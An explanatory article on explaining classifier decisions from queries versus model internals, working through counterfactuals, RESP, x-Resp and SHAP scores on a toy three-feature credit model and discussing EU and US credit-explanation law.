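# Explaining Classifiers from Queries Alone or from the Model's Internals

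## Classifiers, queries and hypothetical inputs

A classifier is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns a label. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", and hospitals use them to flag patients at high risk. The description lists the values of the case's *features*, such as age, income or debt. Some classifiers return only the label. Others return a number, such as an estimated probability of default, and the label depends on whether that number passes a threshold. Many classifiers are made by machine learning, in which a developer fits the rule to past cases instead of writing it by hand. The fitted program may contain millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

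People affected by a classifier's label often want to know the reason for it, as do regulators and developers. Researchers can look for the reason from outside, by feeding the classifier altered records and observing its outputs, or from inside, by reading its parameters, its gradients (the rates at which its output changes as each input changes) or its logical structure.

### A refused applicant asks why

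*Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) gives a typical case. John is an 18-year-old plumber who lives in Harlem, with an income of 70K, debts of 10K and a basic education. His bank turns these facts into a record and runs its classifier on it. The classifier returns a refusal, and John asks the bank why.

He wants a *local explanation*, a reason for the label on one record. A global explanation describes the classifier as a whole, and Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, assign that kind to developers and auditors. RESP and SHAP, the two methods discussed most often below, are local. Each gives every feature of a record a number that measures its contribution to the outcome.

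Suppose a clerk changes the age in John's record to 25, leaves the rest unchanged and runs the classifier again. The altered record is a *hypothetical input*, which doesn't have to describe a real person. The run is a *query*, one call to the classifier on an input the clerk chooses, which returns only the output. A hypothetical input is a *counterfactual* if its label differs from the original label. In Bertossi's example, changing the age to 25 is enough to get the loan. Changing the income to 80K and the address to Brooklyn is also enough, but neither of those two changes works alone.

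Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, linked counterfactual explanations to European data protection law. Their method searches for the record closest to the applicant's own that gets a different label. A counterfactual describes how the program would label a changed record, but making the same change in the applicant's life is much harder than editing the record. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a refused applicant who is given two counterfactuals: cut debt by $5000 and raise savings by half, or find a job that pays $500 more a week. The useful one is whichever is easier for this applicant, and the lender generally cannot know which that is.

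Courts have faced John's question too. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* recounts how an Austrian telephone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract was worth ten euros, and according to heise online's *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request*, the data on file showed very good creditworthiness. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to asking for counterfactuals. The Court also held that handing over the algorithm alone would not be a sufficiently intelligible explanation.

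The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied that duty even to lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The Bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025 (NCLC, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, 2022), but the withdrawal did not repeal the Act.

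### A classifier small enough to print

Real credit models have dozens of features. A toy model with three is easier to follow, and the same one will serve throughout. Each feature takes the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

- x1: the applicant's debts are high relative to income
- x2: the applicant missed a payment in the past year
- x3: the applicant has a short credit history

Label 1 means refused and label 0 means granted. The classifier returns 1 exactly when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) holds, that is, when debts are high and at least one of the other two warning signs is present. The applicant who wants an explanation has the record (1,1,1).

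| x1 | x2 | x3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (the applicant: refused) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight records have the label 0, so the applicant has five counterfactuals. Only (0,1,1), the same person with low debts, differs from (1,1,1) in a single feature. Clearing the missed payment alone doesn't help, because the short history still triggers a refusal. Lengthening the history alone doesn't help either, because the missed payment still triggers one. Doing both gives (1,0,0), and the applicant gets the loan.

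Eight queries fill in this table, and a person who has never seen the program then knows what it returns for every input. With n yes-or-no features the table has 2^n rows, which is over a million for n = 20, so in practice anyone limited to queries sees only part of it.

### Who can ask what

How much of the table a person can fill in, and whether they can look behind it, depends on their access to the classifier.

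| Access | What its holder can obtain | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The label for a submitted record | The applicant, usually for one record; many outside auditors |
| Numerical score | The number from which the label follows | A customer of a paid prediction interface; some outside auditors |
| Gradients | The rate at which the score changes with each feature value | The developer; an auditor under a special arrangement |
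| Full parameters | Every weight and rule in the program | The developer |

Each level of access mostly includes the ones below it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that anyone with a model's weights can compute its probabilities, but not the reverse, and compares an auditor limited to queries to someone who may crash-test a car but not take it apart. Gradients are the exception, because some classifiers have no useful gradients. A decision tree's output, for example, stays flat and then jumps. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) therefore restricts gradient-based searches for counterfactuals to differentiable models. Methods that need only the prediction function work on any model and are called *model-agnostic*.

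*Black-box access*, which covers the top two rows of the table, is the ability to make queries and nothing more. *White-box access* is the ability to read parameters, gradients or structure. Many authors put "grey-box" access in between, but they define it differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as a limited view of the inner workings, such as the activations of single neurons or the probabilities behind an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the position of a firm that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs and settings but not the weights. It is therefore safer to say what a person can obtain.

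The applicant is worst off, because she sees only one label for one record and can query the classifier again only by reapplying. Each new application could also change one of the features, the number of recent inquiries on her credit history, and so spoil the test. Bertossi and colleagues note that banks often refuse people with many such inquiries.

Outside auditors can usually only query a model. Most current third-party evaluations have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe the same restriction for evaluators of the largest AI models. But the auditors of Rotterdam's welfare fraud model could control its parameters and learning goal, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reports. An owner can also let auditors run any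 analysis they like on a model while preventing them from copying its parameters, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls "de facto white-box" access. Owners have commercial reasons to be cautious even about sharing numerical outputs. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returned.

A developer has full access to the model, and in many cases the developer owes the explanation. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that white-box access is the more realistic assumption for people who explain models, and black-box access for people who attack them, yet researchers in both fields tend to assume the opposite. White-box access is realistic for a bank that built its own classifier. It is less realistic in the Austrian case, because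 the company that refused the customer had bought the assessment from another company.

### Two senses of "black box"

Black-box access describes a person's situation, whereas "black box" alone usually describes a model and has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Rudin distinguishes between a model that is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it, and one that is too complicated for any human to understand. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) covers both meanings by defining a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not understandable.

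Secrecy and complexity do not always occur together. Rudin's example of a secret model that is probably simple is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Outsiders may be unable to read such a model or even query it. A large neural network with published weights is public but complicated. Anyone can see its input variables and its form, and can analyse it part by part, but nobody can follow the whole calculation. Some models are both secret and complicated, and Rudin sees a commercial motive for that, since competitors could easily reverse-engineer a secret model that used only a few features.

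Secrecy and complexity also have different remedies. Disclosure removes secrecy, but only for the people who receive it; a proprietary system may be quite transparent to its creators, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) observes. Disclosure does not make a model less complex, which is presumably why the Court of Justice did not accept a bare algorithm as an explanation. A developer who has all the parameters can therefore still face a black box in the sense of complexity, and may choose to study the model through queries despite having access to its internals.

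### Defining a score and computing it

That choice is possible because the definition of an explanation is separate from the method used to compute it. The definition determines which number is correct, and the method calculates that number exactly or approximately.

Suppose a lender's program adds up points and refuses any applicant whose total is above a threshold. Each missed payment adds 3 points, and an applicant has missed two. The score of the missed-payments feature is defined as the amount the total falls when the two missed payments are changed to zero. Someone who can only query the program submits both versions of the record, gets totals of, say, 41 and 35, and subtracts. Someone with the source code reads the coefficient 3 and multiplies it by 2. Both methods must give 6, because the score is defined only in terms of the program's outputs.

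A score of this kind is *behavioural*, meaning that its value for a given record depends only on the function from inputs to outputs and on the *reference distribution*, the probability distribution from which replacement values come (in the lender's case, the replacement is always zero). If two programs return the same output on every possible input, they have the same behavioural scores, whatever their code looks like. RESP and SHAP are behavioural scores.

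Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use this separation to organize 24 algorithms for scores of the SHAP family. The algorithms differ in how they define a feature's absence and in how they make the calculation manageable. Model-agnostic algorithms run on any classifier but involve random sampling, so their answers vary from run to run. Algorithms written for one type of model are much faster. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, make the same distinction. They estimate the values from queries when a function's structure is unknown, and point to exact algorithms for known structures such as linear models and decision trees.

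The definition of a counterfactual also needs only outputs, but *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) recommends using the internals whenever they are available, because finding good counterfactuals through queries can be very difficult. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2020) treats it as an open question for each class of model whether reading the internals makes RESP or SHAP practical to compute, and for some classes it does not.

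Even the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is behavioural, although it usually appears on lists of white-box information. The developer of a neural network can compute it with little extra computation. Someone who receives numerical scores can approximate it, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) notes. One standard way is to query the model with a feature value slightly above and slightly below the original, then divide the difference in output by the distance between the two values. This takes two queries per feature. It rarely works with labels alone, because such a small change seldom flips a label.

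Other explanations depend on how the program reaches its output, and for these queries are not enough. Consider two ways to write the toy classifier:

- Program A grants the loan if x1 is 0. Otherwise it checks x2 and refuses if x2 is 1. Only if x2 is 0 does it go on to x3, refusing if x3 is 1 and granting if x3 is 0.
- Program B is the same with x2 and x3 swapped.

Both programs produce the eight-row table above. For the applicant (1,1,1), Program A finds high debts and a missed payment, then stops without reading the credit history, while Program B finds high debts and a short history, then stops without reading the payment record. An explanation that lists the checks a program ran will therefore differ between the two, even though we cannot tell them apart by querying all eight inputs.

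Bertossi describes the FICO-score as an example of a score that relies on a model's internals. It uses the coefficients and intermediate outputs of two nested logistic regressions (formulas that turn a weighted sum into a probability). Researchers who ask whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning are also asking about the model's internals. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, stress that identical predictions can come from quite different reasoning.

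Queries sometimes reveal a program's parameters. If an outsider knows that a program computes a linear score from n features, they can recover every coefficient with n + 1 well-chosen queries that return the total score. But the outsider had to learn from another source that the program is linear, and that is itself information about its internals.

The distinction helps to interpret experiments that compare levels of access. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, made 24 altered copies with one planted flaw each, and had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit them through a tool that returned only numerical predictions. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two unaltered neural networks, Liu and Yang also supplied the weights and asked the language model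 to write a simpler formula that reproduced the network's output. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in output with the weights and 94.7% without them. The weights made little difference, but both tasks concerned the models' behaviour. Every planted flaw changed the model's output, and a formula that mimics outputs can be checked against outputs alone. If the flaw had been a swap of Program A for Program B, the audit could not have detected it, because no prediction would have changed.

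## The case for explaining a classifier from queries alone

Program A and Program B give every applicant the same label. Researchers who explain classifiers through queries consider that a good reason to leave the difference between the programs out of the explanation. They hold that a refusal is explained by what would have changed it, and that this depends only on the classifier's outputs. Bertossi and colleagues treat the inside of the classifier as irrelevant in setting out the problem, so their definitions apply equally to decision trees, deep neural networks and any other program that returns 0 or 1.

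Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, points out that even when a model's structure and parameters are clear and accessible, inspecting them may not show how relevant a particular feature value was. For example, the toy credit model's whole logic is x1 AND (x2 OR x3), but the applicant cannot tell from this formula how much of her refusal is due to her short credit history. Someone first has to define "how much". COUNTER, RESP and SHAP are three such definitions, and all of them work by comparing outputs.

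### Actual causes and responsibility

A simple way to test whether something is a cause is to remove it and see whether the outcome changes. The test fails when two things are each enough to produce the outcome. Given the applicant's high debts, her missed payment and her short history are each enough, so removing only one would not change the outcome, and the test would wrongly rule out both as causes.

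Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of an *actual cause* (2005) handles such cases by letting an investigator change some other things first. Later researchers simplified the definition for databases and classifiers. In their version, a fact is an actual cause if there is a set of other facts, the *contingency set*, such that changing the set alone doesn't change the outcome, but changing the fact as well does. The missed payment is an actual cause, with the short history as its contingency set. A fact that passes the simple test needs no contingency set and is called a *counterfactual cause*.

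Chockler and Halpern quantified this in *Responsibility and blame* (2004). If the smallest contingency set of a cause has k members, the cause has *responsibility* 1/(1 + k). A cause whose smallest contingency set is empty has responsibility 1, and one whose smallest set has a single member has responsibility 1/2. Anything that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0.

Responsibility is a crude measure, as an example from Bertossi shows. A database lists six links between points, and a query returns "yes" if the links connect a to b. The six links form three routes from a to b: one direct link, a chain of two links and a chain of three. Cutting a off from b means removing a link from every route, so each link has a smallest contingency set of size two and a responsibility of 1/3. Yet the direct link connects a to b by itself, while a link in the longest chain needs two others. Bertossi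 grants that the equal scores may be counterintuitive, and explains that such cases led researchers to consider an alternative, the causal-effect score.

The causal model of a classifier has only one equation, which gives the label from the features, and an investigator can set every feature to any value. Each query evaluates that equation, so the investigator needs nothing else from the classifier. However, the causal model contains no causal links between features, so raising income in it does not reduce debt.

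Wachter and colleagues use counterfactuals without scoring features. If L is the function that gives the label and e is the applicant's record, their search finds a whole record e′ that minimises the distance d(e, e′) subject to L(e′) ≠ L(e). In the toy model, with distance measured as the number of changed features, the applicant learns that lower debts would have got her the loan, but not that clearing the missed payment and lengthening her history would together have done the same. Scores for every feature can reflect both ways of getting the loan.

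### COUNTER: redrawing one feature

Features such as age or birthplace have many possible values, and some changes flip the label while others don't. The COUNTER score, which Bertossi and colleagues introduced, therefore averages over them:

COUNTER(e, F) = L(e) − E[L(e′)]

Here e′ is the record e with feature F redrawn and the other features held fixed, and E is the expected value under the reference distribution. When the label to explain is 1, the score is the probability that redrawing F flips it.

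Bertossi and colleagues use the example of Alice, a refused loan applicant, to show why the average matters. A clerk searches millions of past customers and finds one from Luxembourg who got the loan and matched Alice in everything except birthplace. Birthplace is therefore a counterfactual cause of her refusal, but it is a poor explanation, because the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from her only in birthplace. Her COUNTER score for place of origin is close to zero, so the bank will give her a different reason.

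The score depends on the reference distribution, and choosing a realistic one is a separate problem. For the toy model, we take each feature to be 0 or 1 independently with equal probability. To score x1, we hold x2 and x3 at 1 and redraw x1. The classifier refuses if x1 stays at 1 and grants if it becomes 0, so the expected label is 1/2 and COUNTER is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. To score x2, we hold x1 and x3 at 1. The classifier refuses both (1,1,1) and (1,0,1), so the expected label is 1 and COUNTER is 0. The same holds for x3.

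### RESP: adding a contingency

COUNTER gives zero to the missed payment and the short history, which is the failure of the simple test over again. RESP corrects it by bringing in contingency sets:

RESP(e, F, Γ, w) = (L(e*) − E[L(e″)]) / (1 + |Γ|)

In this formula, Γ is a set of features other than F, |Γ| is the number of features in it, and w lists their new values. Changing those features to w gives the record e*, and redrawing F in e* gives e″. A contingency must leave the label unchanged, so L(e*) must equal L(e).

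Bertossi (2023) describes the search in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*. It starts with an empty Γ, for which the formula reduces to COUNTER. If the result is zero, the search goes through every contingency of one feature, then of two, and so on, stopping at the first size that gives a non-zero result. The RESP score is the largest value found at that size.

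For x1 the search ends immediately, with a RESP score of 1/2. For x2 the empty contingency gives 0, so contingencies of one feature come next:

- Setting x1 to 0 produces (0,1,1). The classifier grants the loan, so this contingency already flips the label and is not allowed.
- Setting x3 to 0 produces (1,1,0), which the classifier still refuses. Redrawing x2 then gives (1,1,0) half the time, a refusal, and (1,0,0) half the time, a grant. The expected label falls from 1 to 1/2.

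Dividing that fall of 1/2 by 1 + 1 gives x2 a RESP score of 1/4. The formula is symmetric in x2 and x3, so x3 also gets 1/4.

### Why x-Resp gives larger numbers

Chockler and Halpern's formula, applied directly to the toy model, gives scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) defines this simpler score, called x-Resp, as 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest contingency set, or 0 for a value that is not an actual cause. High debts (x1) need no contingency, so they score 1. The missed payment and the short history each need the other as a contingency, so each scores 1/2.

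x-Resp registers only that some change of value flips the label. RESP also takes account of how likely a redraw is to produce such a change. A fair coin returns the original value half the time, which is why every RESP score here is exactly half the x-Resp score. If only one applicant in ten had low debts, the RESP score of x1 would drop to 1/10, while its x-Resp score would remain 1.

Bertossi starts from counterfactuals instead. He finds the sets of features that flip the label when changed and contain no smaller set that also flips it. A feature's score is 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest such set that includes it. In the toy model these minimal sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}, so the scores are again 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The two definitions can disagree when changing one feature flips the label and changing another flips it back.

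x-Resp works for features with two values but can mislead when a feature has more. If only one of a feature's k equally likely values flips the label, the feature's x-Resp score is 1 however large k is, but its COUNTER score is 1/k. John, the refused plumber, would get the loan if his age were changed to 25, so his age has an x-Resp score of 1. His income and address score 1/2 each because they flip the decision only when changed together. But Bertossi observes that 25 might be the only age that helps. x-Resp would then still rank age as the main reason for the refusal, even though John would have been refused at almost any other age.

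### SHAP: revealing features one at a time

Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the winnings when they join the team, averaged over every possible joining order.

In SHAP the players are the feature values of the record. The worth of a set S of features is the expected label when the features in S keep the applicant's values and all the others are redrawn:

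v(S) = E[L(e′)], where e′ agrees with e on the features in S

For the toy model, v takes these values:

| Features held at the applicant's values | v |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

The first entry is 3/8 because the classifier refuses three of the eight equally likely records. Holding x1 at 1 leaves four records, and the classifier refuses three of them. Once x1 and x2 are both 1, a refusal is certain whatever x3 is.

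A feature's SHAP score is its average contribution to v over all orders in which the features can be revealed. Three features have six orders:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

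Each order begins at v = 3/8 and ends at v = 1, so every row adds up to 1 − 3/8 = 5/8, and so do the SHAP scores. They divide up the gap between a random applicant's chance of refusal (3/8) and this applicant's certain refusal (1). Bertossi and colleagues see this property as the appeal of SHAP. The RESP scores above happen to sum to 1, but the definition of RESP doesn't require any particular sum.

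### How the scores are related

SHAP can also be written as a sum over sets instead of orders. With n features:

SHAP(e, F) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {F}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain F, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before F. Bertossi and colleagues group the terms by the size of S and call each group a level. The last level has a single term, in which S contains every feature except F. Its weight is (n − 1)! 0! / n! = 1/n. Its first value, v(S ∪ {F}), is the original label L(e), since nothing is redrawn. Its second, v(S), is the expected label when only F is redrawn. The difference between them is COUNTER, so:

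last level of SHAP(e, F) = COUNTER(e, F) / n

In the toy model, the last level contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or 4/24, to x1's total of 11/24. It contributes 0 for x2 and x3, so their 1/12 comes entirely from earlier levels, where other features are also redrawn.

Bertossi and colleagues take the identity mainly as evidence of how different the scores are. COUNTER is one level among n in SHAP, and it equals RESP only when the contingency set is empty. When COUNTER is zero, RESP looks for the smallest set of changes that gives the feature an effect, whereas SHAP averages over all the sets, including those in which the feature has none. This shows in the numbers:

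| Score | x1: high debts | x2: missed payment | x3: short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTER | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x-Resp | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RESP | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SHAP | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

RESP rates high debts twice as important as a missed payment, and SHAP rates them five and a half times as important. The scores can also differ in sign. When the label to explain is 1, RESP cannot be negative, but Bertossi and colleagues found negative SHAP scores in their experiments. Researchers disagree about whether SHAP scores track relevance at all.

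All the values in this table come from the toy classifier's eight-row table and the fair-coin assumption. COUNTER and RESP do not use every row. RESP needs the original record, the three records that differ from it in one feature, and (1,0,0). SHAP needs all eight rows because v of the empty set is an average over every record. On larger classifiers the number of calls becomes a serious obstacle, but each call is still an ordinary query.

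### Writing the interventions as a logic program

Someone working by hand can easily miss a contingency. Bertossi generates the hypothetical inputs with *answer-set programming*, a kind of logic programming. The programmer writes rules that state what must hold, and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy the rules with nothing superfluous. Each such set is called a stable model. In a *counterfactual intervention program*, each stable model describes one way of altering the applicant's record until the label flips.

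The programs in Bertossi's paper attach a marker to each version of the record, and their rules work as follows:

1. The starting facts list the possible values of every feature and the original record, marked as original.
2. The original record, and any record that results from a change, becomes a record in transition.
3. If the classifier gives a record in transition the label 1, one of its features changes to a different value. The rule offers every feature as an alternative, and different choices lead to different stable models.
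4. If the classifier gives a changed record the label 0, that record receives the marker "stop".
5. The solver discards any model in which the changes lead back to the original record.
6. A final rule compares the stopped record with the original and lists the original values that changed.

On the toy classifier, changing x1 gives (0,1,1), which is no longer refused, so the changes stop there. Changing x2 gives (1,0,1), which is still refused, so a second change follows, giving (1,0,0) or (0,0,1). Changing x3 first leads to (1,0,0) or (0,1,0). The number of changed features then determines x-Resp. The record (0,1,1) differs from the original in one feature, so x1 scores 1/1. The record (1,0,0) differs in two, so x2 and x3 each score 1/2. The records (0,0,1) and (0,1,0) also differ in two features, but they do not count, because changing x1 alone would have been enough.

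Programmers can add a *weak constraint*, a condition that the solver may violate, but only as little as possible. Bertossi uses weak constraints to keep only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes. Here only (0,1,1) remains, which identifies high debts as the value with maximum responsibility.

These rules refer to the classifier through a single predicate that takes feature values and returns a label. Bertossi supplies that predicate in three ways, as a list of inputs and outputs, as rules written into the program, and as a Python procedure outside it. His example for the Python version is a decision tree that decides whether to play tennis, and it returns "yes" for a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind. The solver queries the procedure by passing it feature values and getting a label back. With weak constraints, the closest counterfactual is the same day with high humidity,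 whether the tree is inside the logic program or outside it.

Bertossi and Reyes also apply the approach to a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities estimated from 14 past days and picks the label with the larger product. For a hot, rainy day with normal humidity and weak wind, the products are about 0.021 for playing and 0.005 for not playing. Raising the humidity changes them to about 0.011 and 0.018, so the label changes to not playing. This calculation is very different from following the branches of a tree, but the interventions use the same scheme of markers and the same stopping rule.

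The programmer can also rule out unwanted counterfactuals by adding a line. If rain and strong wind never occur together in a region, one constraint removes every hypothetical day that combines them. Another can stop the solver from suggesting that a loan applicant become younger. Bertossi argues that in an ordinary procedural program, the underlying code would have to be modified to make such changes. The solver can also answer questions about all the counterfactuals together, such as whether any feature changes in every one. In the toy model, no feature does, since the applicant can get the loan by changing x1 alone or by changing x2 and x3.

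### One method for every model

A bank that replaces its decision tree with a neural network can keep using the same explanation method, and the scores will mean the same thing. A RESP score of 1/4 for a missed payment refers to the same comparison of outputs for both models, so an auditor can compare the two systems, or the systems of two banks, as long as the reference distribution stays the same. Scores built from the parts of one type of model cannot be compared across model types in this way.

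Because the scores depend only on behaviour, an applicant also gets the same scores from Program A and Program B. Reordering the checks or rewriting the program in another language cannot change the explanations unless it also changes some output. This protects applicants from a lender who wants to make a feature look harmless by restructuring the code.

Bertossi and colleagues compared explanations computed from queries with one built from the classifier's internals. They used a public dataset of 10,459 credit records with 23 features, released by the credit-scoring company FICO for a competition. The classifier had two layers of logistic regression, and they rebuilt it as best they could from an incomplete description. It labelled 1,020 people in the test data as high risk. For each of them, the researchers computed RESP, SHAP and the white-box FICO explanation, which groups the features,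 ranks the groups by their weighted contribution to the result, and takes the leading features from the top two groups.

RESP and the FICO explanation most often rank the same feature first, the time since the last inquiry into the person's credit history. But the external risk estimate was the second most common top feature under RESP and never the top feature under the FICO explanation. One applicant, whose estimated risk of 0.61 was above the threshold of 0.5, had an external risk estimate of 61. Changing it to 81 flipped the label, which neither of the two features that the FICO explanation ranked higher could do alone. Bertossi and colleagues say the difference arises because the FICO explanation uses only the weights attached to the applicant's current values, and so does not account for how much lower the weights of other values are.

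This is good evidence that reading a model's internals does not guarantee a better explanation. It is weaker evidence for using queries. The model contained the weights of the other values, and a white-box method that looked them up would have found the same counterfactual. The comparison also judges the FICO explanation by whether its features can flip the label, which is the standard RESP is built on. RESP had gaps too, since the researchers limited contingency sets to one feature and 101 of the 1,020 people got no explanation.

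### Counterfactuals in European law

Wachter and colleagues examine how counterfactual explanations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could help people understand a decision, contest it, or alter future ones. A counterfactual may serve one of these purposes and not another. In Bertossi's example, a moving company's classifier rejects Mary for a job. Changing her recorded gender from F to M, with everything else the same, reverses the result. She can do little with this as advice, but it gives her strong grounds for a complaint. John's counterfactual, with a higher income and a Brooklyn address, shows no wrongdoing, but he could act on it.

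The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the Austrian credit case, the company had told the customer only that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should also receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

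In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both the bare formula and a detailed description of every step as explanations. It held that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find information about counterfactuals "sufficiently transparent and intelligible". The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Both texts permit counterfactual information without requiring it, and leave the choice to the national court.

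Two other parts of the judgment favour explanation by queries. The judges held that a company has a duty to explain even when the operations are complex. Even if nobody can follow a lender's neural network, the lender can run it on altered records and report the results. The judges also found that Austria's general rule denying people access to information that would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

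Counterfactuals often avoid that conflict. A lender can keep its formula secret and still tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with lower debts, although enough of these answers can reveal a simple formula. A court can also easily check the statement by ordering the lender to run the classifier on the changed record. That matters in the Austrian case, where the information the customer received did not match the actual assessment.

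But the judgment requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data were used. It does not define the right to an explanation in terms of outputs. Suppose the lender in the toy example runs Program A, which never reads this applicant's credit history. RESP still gives the missed payment and the short history 1/4 each, and SHAP gives them 1/12 each. The applicant would reasonably conclude that both counted against her. She would be right about what would have changed the result but wrong about which data the program used in her case, and no further query could correct that error.

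## The case for reading the inside of the model

A lender who runs Program A can open the source code and see that the program never read the applicant's credit history. Supporters of white-box explanation think every explanation should likewise describe how the classifier produced its output. They believe that no list of inputs and outputs, however long, can do this.

Ju and colleagues distinguish between a *faithful* explanation, which reflects the model's actual reasoning, and a *plausible* one, which merely convinces people. The two can differ because models often reason in ways that no person would. Ju and colleagues trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. When they deleted the questions, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. An explanation that pointed to words in the question would seem plausible to most people, but it would be wrong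 for many of these answers. However, they discovered this by altering inputs, so queries can expose strange reasoning when it affects the output, and the white-box case is strongest when the reasoning can't be detected from the output.

### A feature that the program reads and then cancels

Suppose the toy lender adds a fourth feature to each record. It is called x4 and equals 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district. Program C then works in two steps:

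1. It computes a first total, s = 2·x1 + x2 + x3 + 5·x4.
2. It computes a second total, t = s − 5·x4, and refuses the loan if t is 3 or more.

Step 1 adds five points for the district and step 2 subtracts them, which leaves t = 2·x1 + x2 + x3. This total reaches 3 exactly when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) holds, so Program C gives every applicant the same label as Programs A and B. The table of inputs and labels now has sixteen rows, but changing the district, x4, never changes the label. With fair-coin features, x4's COUNTER, RESP and SHAP scores are all zero.

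Yet the program did use her district. That could matter in law, since the Court of Justice wants customers to be able to understand which of their personal data a company used. It also matters to the developer. If a colleague later caps the first total at 4, every resident of the district gets a loan, because step 2 then lowers their total from 4 to −1. Applicants outside the district see no change. The developer could not have discovered this risk by querying the original program.

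Queries miss x4 because changing it in the record changes it in both steps at once. Someone with the code can change x4 in step 1 only and see t jump by five points. A supporter of queries can reply that the applicant asked what would have got her the loan, and moving house would not have. That is a good answer to her question, but it doesn't tell an auditor which data the program processed.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

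An explainer with access to the internals can still fail to detect x4. Many methods read the weights only to calculate quantities that the model's outputs already determine, chiefly the gradient.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the predicted probability as a local explanation in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. For each feature, the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. A developer calculates the gradient by working backwards through the model and multiplying the rates of change at each step. In Program C, the total t depends on x4 through two routes, with rates of +5 and −5. These sum to zero, so the gradient misses the district, as the queries did.

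Gradients also fail where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

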